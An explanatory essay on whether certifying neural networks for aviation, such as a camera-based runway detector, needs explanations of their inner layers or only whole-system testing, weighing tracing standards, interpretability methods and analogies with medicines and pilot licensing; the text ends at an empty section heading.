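# Whether safety certification needs explanations of a neural network's inner layers, or only debugging does

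## What certification checks, and what it means to explain a network's inner layers

Safety certification is a formal finding, by an authority or an independent body, that a product meets set safety requirements. Its methods were developed for hardware and for software that people write line by line. A neural network is instead a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them, which a training procedure sets automatically from example data. Neural networks have outperformed hand-written programs at tasks such as recognising objects in camera images, and manufacturers now want to use them in aircraft, trains and cars.

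A neural network's inner layers are the stages of computation between its input and its output. Engineers can print every number in those layers and still not know what the numbers represent. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, say that understanding them may help with development and debugging but is unnecessary for certification, which judges how the whole system performs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) disagrees and wants explanations included in the certification evidence.

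### From hazards to numbers

Aircraft certification starts with functional hazard analysis, in which engineers list what the aircraft must do, ask how each function could fail, and grade each failure by its worst effect. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines the grades for large airplanes in an advisory circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). A catastrophic failure normally destroys the aircraft and kills several people. A hazardous one may seriously injure or kill a small number of people other than the flight crew. A major one significantly reduces safety margins and may cause injuries.

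The grade then determines how often the failure may happen and how rigorous development must be. The allowed failure probability is measured per use or per hour within the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. The development assurance level runs from A, for functions whose failure would be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure would have no effect on safety. Durand and colleagues, two of them engineers at the autonomous-flight company Xwing, apply the scheme to an aircraft that lands using a camera. The table compares their allowed failure probabilities with the FAA's.

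| Severity | Assurance level | Example from Durand and colleagues | Their allowance, per approach | FAA limit, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | Wrong pitch angle | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Hazardous | B | Wrong latitude | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Major | C | Runway not detected | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |

The runway detector is the only neural network in this scheme. Durand and colleagues call their figures notional. The two columns of probabilities use different units, but for an aircraft that flew one approach per hour, the paper's allowance for a missed runway would be ten times the FAA's limit for a major failure.

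The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the figure of one in a billion from a target of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million flight hours. It assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 separate failure conditions that could kill, so each one is allowed a hundredth of the target rate, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, and it treats a design that meets the required probabilities as having "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" in its favour. Part of the reason is that probabilities suit component failures, which happen at rates engineers can estimate, better than design mistakes, which are present in every copy from the first day. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) describes the same division in the general industrial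 standard IEC 61508, which sets a maximum permissible probability for random faults but calls for methods that prevent systematic errors.

Engineers can catch design mistakes in simple equipment by testing everything. The FAA accepts that this may be impossible for complex systems, because nobody can list all their possible states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. Testing is therefore supplemented by development assurance, in which developers show that they worked in a disciplined way, with complete and correct requirements and a design that meets them. The worse the possible outcome, the more discipline they must show. Aviation was using this kind of evidence long before anyone proposed putting neural networks in aircraft. Test results and evidence about development can together form a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

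### Tracing a requirement to code, and where a network breaks the trace

DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software, relies heavily on tracing. Engineers link each requirement to the code that implements it, the test cases that check that code, and the test results. The link can be simple. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) gives an example in which an engineer types a requirement's number, REQ_123, by hand in a comment above the function that fulfils it. Tracing is useful because it exposes gaps. If a requirement has no code, somebody probably forgot to write it, and code with no requirement may be useless or may do something nobody asked for.

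A requirement such as "recognise obstacles in an urban setting" is too broad to write code from directly. Engineers therefore split it into low-level requirements, each precise enough that a programmer could write the code from it alone. This step fails for a neural network. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that if engineers knew how to split obstacle recognition this way, they could program the pieces and wouldn't need a network. On this view, the difficulty comes from the task as much as from the technology. Computer-vision researchers tried for decades to find such a split, and networks then outperformed their methods.

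A trained network does not resemble code either. Its written program is short and generic, specifying only how to multiply and add, while its parameters, which are values in memory, determine its behaviour. Engineers derive a yaw controller's settings from physics and requirements, but nobody derives a network's parameters that way. Durand and colleagues add that different inputs bring different parameters into play.

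Not all machine learning has this problem. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by a mainly French group of engineers from aviation, rail and car companies, gives the example of decision trees. A decision tree is also learned from data, but an engineer can read its branches from root to leaf as a full set of low-level requirements.

The models that Durand and colleagues consider stop learning before they enter service, and from then on they always return the same output for the same input. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) is therefore mistaken about these systems when it argues that networks fail the traditional scheme because the same input can give different outputs. The paper also quotes a better explanation, from a report by EASA and the company Daedalean: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical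 rather than deterministic." Training pushes a network towards the requirement over many examples but does not guarantee that the network will meet it on any particular one.

Working habits also clash. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) contrasts machine-learning teams, who move repeatedly between data and model, with aviation standards, in which documents pass through a series of approval stages. This seems the lesser problem, since DO-178C, as Aravantinos and Diehl note, imposes no order of work as long as the finished documents justify the finished product.

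They propose tracing the training data, the network's architecture and the training settings instead of low-level requirements. They drop the low-level tests and replace the high-level ones with a set of test examples, on which nobody expects a perfect score. EASA's concept of learning assurance, a programme of planned checks on the data, the training and the trained model, has a similar aim. An auditor gets a record of how the network was produced, but not an account of what it computes.

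### A network small enough to read

Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, use a toy network that makes the idea of inner layers concrete. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two inner layers of two units ("neurons") each. Each neuron adds up its inputs with certain weights and replaces any negative result with zero:

- First inner layer: z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- Second inner layer: z₃ = max(0, z₁ + 3z₂) and z₄ = max(0, −z₁ + 2z₂)
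- Outputs: y₁ = z₃ and y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

For the inputs x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the first layer gives 3 and 1, the second gives 6 and 0, and the outputs are 6 and −12.

With so few numbers, a person can work out what the layers do. The neuron z₂ measures how far x₁ exceeds x₂, and is zero otherwise. For inputs that are not negative, the output y₁ is therefore the sum of the two inputs plus three times any excess of x₁ over x₂. This is an inner-layer explanation, meaning a human-understandable account of what a network's inner layers compute. It also shows that raising x₂ lowers y₁ while x₁ is the larger input, but raises y₁ once x₂ is larger.

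A tester who knew nothing about the layers could also have found this reversal by trying points on both sides of the line x₁ = x₂. That is easy with two input variables, but a camera image has many thousands, and nobody knows beforehand where the reversals occur.

In the toy network, anyone can change the 3 in the second layer to a 4 and recompute the output, and the usual training methods work by calculating such effects. Taken literally, then, Durand and colleagues go too far when they write that the number of parameters makes it impossible to trace the effect of a single one on the output. A network is obscure because nobody can name the requirement that made that parameter a 3, and because a given neuron in a large network may not measure anything people have a word for.

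### Kinds of explanation

Much of the literature on "explainable AI" is about explaining why a model gave one particular output, which is narrower than explaining its inner layers. The most common form of this output-level explanation is a score for each input feature. In an image, the features are pixels or patches, and colouring them by score produces a heatmap.

Integrated gradients, one way to compute the scores, moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline input to the actual one and measures how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way. A feature's score is the average response to it multiplied by the change in its value. SHAP, another popular method, uses an idea from game theory. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in output that each one causes. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the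 model's outputs, and fits a simple linear formula to them.

On the toy network, where the inputs x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 gave y₁ = 6, integrated gradients with a zero baseline attributes +8 to x₁ and −2 to x₂. SHAP, with zero replacing missing features, attributes +6.5 and −0.5. Both pairs add up to 6, but their values for x₂ differ fourfold. LIME finds the formula 4x₁ − 2x₂ if its altered copies stay close to the original. All three are correct by their own definitions, but none shows that the effect of x₂ reverses at nearby inputs. LIME and SHAP use only inputs and outputs, so a company could supply such explanations for a network whose inner layers nobody had examined.

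Fresz and colleagues describe a further weakness of heatmaps, which mark a region of the image without showing whether its shape or its texture mattered. Concept-based methods try to do better by using ideas that people already have. In a typical version, researchers collect pictures of striped things, find the pattern of inner-layer activity that sets those pictures apart, and measure how much the output changes as that pattern grows stronger. Mechanistic interpretability works from the bottom up. Researchers break the exact computation into parts, look for groups of neurons ("circuits") that carry out a recognisable step, and test their interpretation by altering those neurons and observing the output. The account of z₂ above is a small example.

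EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* similarly distinguishes explanations of the model itself from explanations of an output. For image networks, the methods it lists for explaining the model include visualizing the filters that a layer applies and searching for the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly.

Formal verification also works with the inside of a network, so it is easy to confuse with explanation. It is a mathematical proof that a model has a stated property for every input in a given range. In the toy network, z₃ and z₄ cannot be negative, so y₁ is never negative and y₂ is never positive. Therefore y₂ cannot exceed y₁ for any input. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, which testing could not, but it does not show what z₃ and z₄ represent.

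Explanations also differ in who they are for. Development explainability serves engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, who have time and training. Operational explainability serves the people using the system, such as the flight crews, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers in EASA's examples. The two groups' needs can conflict. Delseny and colleagues observe that an operator who must suddenly take over from an automated system does not need to know its internal logic, and that explaining it may do harm when the operator has only seconds to act. The dispute over inner layers is about development explainability, so a well-designed cockpit display does not settle it.

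### Useful, sufficient, necessary

Delseny and colleagues list as an open challenge how far, if at all, certification needs explainability. Fresz and colleagues distinguish using an explanation to help developers debug from using it to give a certifier assurance. Success in one role is weak evidence about the other, so it helps to ask three questions separately.

Explaining a network's inner layers is useful if it helps engineers find or repair faults. One such fault is reliance on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the available data but not in all real use. For example, a runway detector might respond to the grass beside the tarmac. Durand and colleagues accept that explanation might be useful in this sense, and a few well-documented cases would be enough to show that it is.

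An explanation of the inner layers would be sufficient if a safety case could rely on it without tests of the system. The account of y₁ in the toy network comes close, because anyone can calculate y₁ from it. An account of a few circuits in a network with millions of parameters leaves most of the network's behaviour unexamined.

Explaining a network's inner layers is necessary for certification only if it would catch safety-relevant faults that would escape every other kind of evidence a developer could feasibly gather. Deciding whether it is necessary therefore requires studying that other evidence as well as explanation methods. Anyone who calls inner-layer explanation unnecessary is also claiming that the other evidence is enough. That evidence includes black-box testing (which judges a system only by its inputs and outputs), proofs, development records and safeguards elsewhere in the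 aircraft. Together, these must show that the system meets the failure probability set by the hazard analysis, and they may well be enough to show 10⁻⁴ per approach but not 10⁻⁹.

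## The argument that whole-system performance is enough

Durand and colleagues had a real aircraft in mind. Xwing was using their method to supplement the FAA's certification process for an autonomous cargo plane, and their worked example is the runway detector. Durand and colleagues "choose not to open the AI black box". Their argument has four premises:

1. Network designs are too numerous, and change too quickly, for an authority to certify them one by one. Applicants also customise even the few well-established designs.
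2. A rule that allowed only interpretable models would exclude some of the best-performing ones, and aviation would lose the safety improvements they offer.
3. Authorities already qualify hardware by its performance, and can treat a trained network in the same way.
4. Safety is a property of the whole system. The network is a small part of it, and other components check the network's output.

They conclude that a certifier can judge the whole system without inner-layer explanation, though it might help accident investigators as well as developers.

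The variety of designs and the cost of banning opaque models show, at most, that looking inside a network is difficult or expensive. Authorities require flight tests even though they are expensive. The claim that explaining inner layers is unnecessary therefore depends on the comparison with hardware and on the protection other components provide.

### How hard it is to look inside

For each application, an authority would have to understand only the one trained model submitted, not every design in the research literature. Durand and colleagues themselves require that model to stay fixed in service. But because designs vary, a method developed to explain one network may not work on the next.

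*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both points on the same landing task. The researchers trained a network to locate the four corners of a runway. They chose a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, because its inner layers are easier to analyse than those of the type of network used in earlier work. They then broke down the activity in its last inner layer into 512 recurring patterns. They classed patterns as "content", such as runway edges, if they appeared about equally often in images from two simulators and two satellite services, and as "style", such as rendering artefacts, if they were concentrated in one or two of those sources.

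About 82% of the network's reliance fell on content patterns. This is encouraging, but the dividing line was the median, so half the patterns counted as content by definition. A second network, which was not pretrained on other images, scored 80% even though its typical error was 3.2 pixels instead of 1.9, so the score did not distinguish the better network from the worse one. Valentin and colleagues also accept that such a network cannot yet be fully explained. Partial inspection is feasible, at least when engineers choose a design that allows it.

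The premise that interpretable models are less accurate is plausible for vision, where networks have outperformed hand-written methods, although Durand and colleagues do not measure how much accuracy an interpretable runway detector would lose. But this is only a reason not to ban complex models. An authority could allow a complex model and still ask the applicant to explain as much of the inner layers as it can.

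### The components around the network

In the Xwing design, the network estimates the positions of the runway's corners but never moves the controls. Conventional software tracks the corners from frame to frame and calculates the aircraft's position from them. A health monitor checks whether the network's confidence is high enough, whether the corners form a plausible shape, whether this is the expected runway, and whether the estimated position has suddenly jumped. The system also compares the calculated position with satellite navigation and with the instrument landing system, which guides aircraft by radio beams from the ground.

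These checks would stop many errors, but they are not all independent, because the confidence score comes from the same network whose mistakes it is supposed to reveal. A runway outline with the right shape in slightly the wrong place would pass the shape check. Valentin and colleagues estimate that an error of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres, mainly along the approach path. Satellite navigation or the radio beams could expose such an error, but the camera is most valuable when those aids are missing or faulty, and then they cannot check it.

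The allowed failure probability also depends on these checks. The network's limit of 10⁻⁴ per approach applies only to failing to detect a runway. Durand and colleagues list no limit for reporting a runway in the wrong place, although their limit for a wrong latitude is a thousand times lower. If the monitors could miss a wrongly located runway and let it corrupt the aircraft's position, the network might have to meet a much stricter limit.

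Other work supports the approach mainly at modest levels of risk. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites successful attempts to fit machine learning into the conventional process up to assurance level C, the level of the Xwing detector. It also cites a literature review that found no single method is enough at every level, because runtime monitors, limits built into the architecture and formal verification each meet only some certification objectives. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) also relies on continuous performance evaluation and data quality, and its title limits the proposal to low-criticality uses.

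### Conditions and records

The argument also depends on a complete operational design domain. Applicants must list every condition, such as location, weather, time of day and runway type, and estimate how often each occurs. The failure probability is an average over these conditions, weighted by those estimates, so it will be wrong if the estimates are wrong. It also leaves out any condition that nobody listed. According to the FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), aircraft occasionally meet conditions outside the planned boundaries, and the pilot must then manage with whatever is available.

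The test images must represent that domain, and developers must never see them. Durand and colleagues want an internal certification team, possibly working with FAA-designated engineers, to hold back part of the data from every collection campaign. Images from the same landing must not appear in both the training and certification sets. When a model fails, the team may tell developers what kind of situation caused the failure, but may not give them the images for retraining. Xwing also reduces surprises by training on every runway where it expects the aircraft to land, including those at diversion airports.

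Showing that the test images cover the domain is harder. Durand and colleagues propose two tools for this. One is a pair of FAA statistical indicators, which at the time worked only for a single neuron without an activation function (the step that replaced negative results with zero in the toy network). The other is a "distribution discriminator" from the report by EASA and Daedalean.

The model must also be frozen, because a model that kept learning would soon differ from the one that passed the tests. Moving a frozen model to an aircraft computer can change its numbers slightly, so the final tests must use the converted version. Finally, the monitors must be conventional software that has gone through the usual certification process.

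Given these conditions, Durand and colleagues would require tracing only the model (its architecture, settings and parameters) and the certification dataset, so that a certifier can rebuild the model and repeat the tests. They recommend tracking the training data, random seeds and logs as good internal practice, but doubt that certification needs them, since the same training data could produce many different models. Their requirements are much lighter than those of EASA's learning assurance.

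They concede that EASA, the European regulator, considers an estimate of the failure probability necessary but not sufficient, and wants further evidence of the model's performance. Their paper explains only how to support the estimate. The concession does not mean that inner layers must be explained, because black-box tests could also supply the further evidence.

An earlier proposal from another group at Xwing, *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023), used nearly the same method but gave explanation a somewhat larger role in certification. Both groups treat the trained model as a black box and judge it statistically. But Gariel and colleagues expect any model to fail on some certification images, and suggest that explaining those failures during certification could help people understand how the model goes wrong. They mention LIME as a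 tool for examining failures during development, so they may mean explanations of the model's outputs rather than its inner layers.

### The comparison with hardware

When engineers test a physical component, they learn about more than the cases they tested, because they usually know the physics. Gariel and colleagues themselves contrast radar with cameras in this respect. Engineers can analyse a radar from the bottom up because they can model the behaviour of the energy it sends out at every step and process the echo with well-understood mathematics. A camera system has many unknowns that nobody can practically model, so engineers must train a network and measure the results.

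The difference between a mechanical part and a neural network matters most for untested inputs. If a bracket holds at two loads, an engineer has good physical reasons to expect it to hold at the loads in between. Gariel and colleagues warn that a network's output can change suddenly between two nearly identical images. A tester therefore needs to test many more points, or have some other reason to believe the network behaves smoothly.

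Aviation does not judge all hardware by performance alone. DO-254, *Design Assurance Guidance for Airborne Electronic Hardware*, exists because complex chips can contain design mistakes that tests miss. Backup units also help less with networks than with radios, because two radios seldom break at the same moment, while two copies of a network will make the same mistake on the same image.

The comparison still has some legal force. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the rules for aircraft equipment are performance-based, requiring a system to do its intended job without introducing an unacceptable hazard. Durand and colleagues' argument fits these rules better than it fits the conventional assurance methods used to comply with them, which the roadmap describes as assuming that a designer can explain every aspect of the design.

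### The comparison with medicines

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. If trials can justify giving people a drug that nobody fully understands, perhaps tests can do the same for a neural network. A developer of autonomous shuttles, writing for the World Economic Forum (2018), proposed testing self-driving cars the way companies test new medicines.

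The philosopher Alex John London gave the most careful version of this argument in 2019, when he opposed a general requirement that medical AI be explainable. London traces the demand for explanations to fields such as structural engineering, where experts know most of the relevant causes. Medical knowledge is much less complete, and plausible theories have led doctors astray. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because those people had more cancer and more deaths than the control group.

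About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, even though theories of disease guide the choice of what to try. London argues that in such a field, careful testing is a better guide than a convincing explanation, and that preferring a less accurate system because people can understand it may lead to deaths. London also argues that regulators should limit each system to the tasks on which it has proved accurate, compare it with existing care in prospective trials, and keep auditing it in use.

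London restricts the argument to fields where causal knowledge is lacking. Engineers lack it for only some parts of an aircraft. They can calculate the load on a wing, but nobody can write down a full set of rules for recognising a runway by sight. London's reasoning therefore applies better to the runway detector than to the rest of the aircraft.

Medicines and neural networks can both do worse in use than in tests because the cases differ, as when patients in a clinic are older or sicker than those in the trial. But bodies vary, so a rare drug reaction usually affects scattered individuals, and a doctor can often stop the treatment. If low sun makes a network miss a runway, it may do so for every aircraft on that approach, seconds before landing. Patients also accept a drug's risks because they are already ill. Airline passengers start from a very low risk, so only a small increase from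 a new component would be acceptable.

A well-known case shows a weakness in London's position. A network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as safer than average. They did survive more often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Critics cite the case to show that models must be interpretable. London replies that the prediction was correct for patients under standard care, and that the error would lie in using it to decide who needs care. That is fair, but someone has to recognize that error before the system is used that way. Test data from the same hospitals would contain the same pattern, so good test results would not reveal the problem. A prospective trial might reveal it, but only by exposing patients to the error.

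The amount of human supervision also matters. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, advises against black-box systems that act autonomously, but not against all unexplained medical AI. The Xwing network falls somewhere between autonomous and supervised, since no person approves each output but conventional software checks it.

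### The comparison with human pilots

Examiners license pilots without knowing what happens in their brains. London makes a similar point about doctors, who rely on associations they often cannot describe and whose stated reasons may be rationalisations. Requiring an explanation of a network's inner layers can therefore seem inconsistent.

Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle, in the University of Michigan's *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?*, argue that self-driving vehicles should pass a licensing test as people do, partly because sensors and software differ between manufacturers. Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026), in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, suggest that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists. Building trust is a reason to hold the exam, but people might also trust a car that had passed an inadequate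 one.

A driving exam works for people because examiners can assume many abilities that it barely tests. Koopman (2020), in *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)*, points out that applicants must also prove their age, so a 12-year-old who drives perfectly still gets no licence. Being 16 is a proxy for those other abilities, such as becoming more cautious when a situation is unclear and improvising when something strange happens. Koopman considers machine learning notoriously bad at recognising situations it can't handle.

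Pilot qualification rests on a similar assumption. According to *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a University of Maryland thesis, naval officials clear an aircraft through an engineering process, but qualifying a military pilot is "largely a trust process", in which a commanding officer relies on the pilot's judgement when things go wrong. The FAA warns against extending that trust to software, whose malfunctions it calls "notably different" from a human's. Both people and networks can misread an unusual scene, but examiners have long experience of how people behave outside the exam and no comparable experience with a new network.

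The most detailed of these licensing proposals requires more than an exam. In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) would license a system only for particular missions and conditions, and widen the licence as evidence accumulates. A reconnaissance drone might first be licensed to fly only over flat ground in light winds, then in stronger winds or among obstacles but not both, and eventually for general use. They conclude that traditional testing will generally not be enough, and supplement it with formal methods during development, explicit models of the intended behaviour and monitoring in operation.

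In place of the minimum age of 16 for human drivers, Koopman proposes a rigorous engineering process. Neither proposal requires inner-layer explanation, so someone can reject the driving-test analogy and still agree with Durand and colleagues. However, in a 2018 paper, Koopman and Michael Wagner recommended building in points where engineers can observe intermediate results, to help ensure that vehicles "pass the right tests for the right reason".

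## The argument that certifiers need to know why a model works

A system that passes its tests for the wrong reason may fail when conditions differ from those in the tests. Engineers who want certification evidence to include explanations hope to catch such systems before they fail. Delseny and colleagues define understanding a system as being able to work out what it will do without running an experiment. Testers cannot try every input, but a certifier who understood a network in this sense could judge its behaviour on untested inputs.

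Delseny and colleagues give two safety reasons for explaining a network. An authority could have more confidence in a design it can follow, and people who supervise a system could control it better, as when a doctor reviews a diagnosis proposed by software. The supervisors' needs belong to operational explainability, so only the authority's confidence bears on the inner layers. But they see no guarantee that anyone can produce precise enough explanations, and no established way to prove an explanation correct. They would let a model stay a black box if the safety assessment requires nothing more. They also think the evidence can be adjusted, so a developer who fully proves the top-level requirements might skip some intermediate steps, while one whose final checks are weak would have to do more.

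Borg (2019), in *Explainability First!*, argues more firmly that engineers must find ways to explain why car software that uses neural networks is safe before anyone can certify it. Borg asks what a safety requirement should be traced to when a neural network implements it. It could be traced to the code that calls the network, the architecture, the parameters or particular training examples, and assessors might want several of these.

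But someone can explain why a system is safe without explaining what its inner layers compute. In *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017), Borg, Englund and Duran had listed three possible end points for the trace: a "safety cage" around an opaque network, a human-interpretable model of the network, or the examples used to train and test it. Only the interpretable model requires anyone to understand the network. The monitors in the Xwing design are a kind of safety cage, so Durand and colleagues could accept Borg's conclusion without examining the inner layers. The case for examining them needs more specific arguments.

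### Behaviour that nobody asked for

A certifier has to establish that a system does what its designers intended and that anything else it does is safe. The FAA included both requirements in its "Overarching Properties", a project begun in 2016 to find a short list of properties that would be enough for certification. One of these properties, innocuity, requires that any part of the implementation not needed for the intended behaviour have no unacceptable effect on safety.

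Ordinary tests are poorly suited to finding unintended behaviour, because engineers derive each test from a requirement and no requirement describes behaviour that nobody intended. In hand-written software, engineers address this by tracing the code back to requirements. In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) conclude that without this trace the usual activities cannot guarantee the absence of unintended behaviour. They suggest that explanation could restore some of the lost confidence where safety is highly critical.

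Training can produce unintended behaviour even when the data look safe. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, studied networks that advise a self-driving car on a motorway. Each network took 84 inputs describing the car's own speed, the nearest vehicles and the road, and suggested how fast to move sideways and how much to accelerate. The researchers checked that no training example showed the car swerving left when another vehicle was on that side. They calculated the largest sideways speed that each network could suggest in that situation, and found that not all the networks met the safety requirement. For five networks of different sizes, trained on the same data, this maximum ranged from about 0.5 to 2.1 metres per second. For a sixth, the search for the maximum ran out of time, but about three hours of computing proved that the speed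 could never exceed 3 metres per second.

Cheng and colleagues want to replace the lost trace with one that links each neuron to a recognisable feature that activates it. An auditor could then go through a runway detector's neurons as a reviewer goes through lines of code, asking what each one is for. A neuron that responded to grass would need a justification. But Cheng and colleagues found that the techniques of the time could only partly link neurons to such features.

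Researchers have since come much closer. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, label neurons automatically. For each neuron, their program collects the image patches that activate it most, passes them to a second model trained on images and text, and looks for the concept that fits them best. It also scores how much each neuron contributes to the output. An auditor can then sort the neurons by whether they match a listed valid concept, a listed spurious concept or neither.

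Late in 2026, several groups reported that single neurons are easier to interpret than most of the field had thought. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons were interpretable. In language models, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues' *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) found that neurons can be described concisely and that their activity is predictable.

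So the trace that Cheng and colleagues asked for now looks feasible for many neurons, but it would still fall short of a safety argument. The label "grass" doesn't show whether a detector depends on grass or uses it harmlessly as one clue among many. Neurons without labels matter most for innocuity, because unrequested behaviour could remain in them. The labels in Dreyer and colleagues' method also depend on a second neural network, whose mistakes would carry over into the audit.

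Aviation authorities accept some parts that nobody outside the manufacturer fully understands. Delseny and colleagues give the example of complex commercial processors in flight computers, which authorities accept partly because millions of other devices use them, their known faults are recorded, and new faults appear less and less often. A processor also has a strictly defined instruction set. A network trained for one landing system has neither that service history nor such a strictly defined interface, so its developer must find other evidence that it contains nothing dangerous.

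That evidence does not have to be an explanation. In the motorway study, a calculation identified the unsafe networks without anyone needing to know what any neuron represented. But the researchers could do the calculation only because they had thought of the dangerous manoeuvre and written it as a formula, and it is harder to rule out behaviour that nobody has thought of.

### Two hypotheses that predict the same test results

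Suppose a certifier sees a 10% chance that a runway detector relies on a shortcut, the grass beside the tarmac. In real use, one approach in a hundred has no grass, perhaps because of snow or desert, and on those approaches a detector with the shortcut misses the runway 10% of the time. In all other cases the failure probability is 10⁻⁵. The figures are invented, but they show how the reasoning works:

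- With the shortcut, the overall failure probability is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1.01 × 10⁻³.
- Without it, the failure probability is 10⁻⁵.
- Weighted by the certifier's 10% and 90%, the expected failure probability is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

This is just above the limit of 10⁻⁴ that Durand and colleagues set for a missed runway. If the developer now runs a million test approaches, all with grass, both hypotheses predict about ten failures, so a good result cannot favour one over the other. The certifier's 10% does not change, and the expected failure probability stays above the limit.

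An inspection of the inner layers might distinguish the two. Suppose it detects the shortcut 80% of the time when it exists and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when it doesn't. The chance that the shortcut exists and the inspection misses it is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the chance that there is no shortcut and no alarm is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. If the inspection finds nothing, the probability of a shortcut is 0.02 ÷ 0.875, or about 2.3%, and the expected failure probability falls to about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵.

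| Evidence | Chance of the shortcut | Expected failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of clean tests with grass | 10% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Inspection finds nothing | 2.3% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Inspection raises an alarm | 64% | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 50 clean tests without grass | 0.06% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The inspection helps the certifier reject dangerous detectors, but it does not make any detector safer. It helps only if an alarm is more likely when the shortcut is present than when it is absent. If both rates were 50%, or both 80%, the probability that a detector has the shortcut would still be 10% after the inspection. The benefit of explanation in certification therefore depends on measured detection and false-alarm rates, not on how convincing an explanation looks.

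The result also depends on the certifier's first guess, for which there may be little evidence. If that guess were 9% instead of 10%, the detector would just meet the limit without any inspection. Because the example is so close to the limit, an inspection that caught only 16% of shortcuts would be enough, with the same false-alarm rate. If the limit were 2 × 10⁻⁵, the inspection would have to catch more than 91% of shortcuts.

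Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove a general version of the argument. They start with a reliable model and make a copy that gives extra weight to one input feature, which is zero throughout the certification data. The two models produce identical outputs on those data, so their accuracy and every other statistic calculated from the outputs are identical. Any detector that uses only such statistics will flag the altered model exactly as often as it wrongly flags the reliable one. In a simulation, the two models matched on every certification measure, but their accuracies were 0.41 and 0.82 once the feature became active. A second theorem shows that the models remain hard to tell apart when the feature is almost always zero.

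Shakhovska and colleagues conclude from this that finding such a fault before deployment requires access to the model's structure. The theorem supports that only if the tester cannot choose new inputs, because a tester who can choose them could switch the feature on and watch the output change. The structural measure in the proof is the sensitivity of the model's score to each input. A tester who sees the score could estimate this without looking inside the model, by changing each input slightly in turn. The measure also compares the model with a reference known to be reliable, which a certifier assessing a new design will seldom have.

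The same reply applies to the runway detector. A tester who thinks the detector might rely on grass can test it on approaches over snow or desert. A detector with the shortcut would fail about one in ten of these, so it would have about a 0.5% chance of passing 50 independent approaches without a failure. As the table shows, 50 passes would reassure the certifier more than the inspection did, without anyone looking inside the network.

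A tester might also find the fault without thinking of grass. Among 10,000 approaches drawn at random from real use, about 100 would have no grass, and a detector with the shortcut would fail about ten times, while a sound one would probably not fail once. The argument from indistinguishable hypotheses therefore works only when the test data are missing the same situations as the training data. That can easily happen if one company collects both at the same airports, just as test data from the same hospitals would have hidden the problem in the pneumonia model.

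Inspection has the advantage when nobody has noticed such a gap in the data. But as Dreyer and colleagues point out, the established ways of auditing for concepts look only for concepts that a person has already named, so an auditor who never thought of grass would not find it. Their own method also shows the neurons that match nothing the auditor expected. If one of these neurons responded to grass, the developer could run the 50 approaches over snow or desert. The safety case could then rest on those results, although only the inspection had suggested the test.

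### When the explanation is wrong

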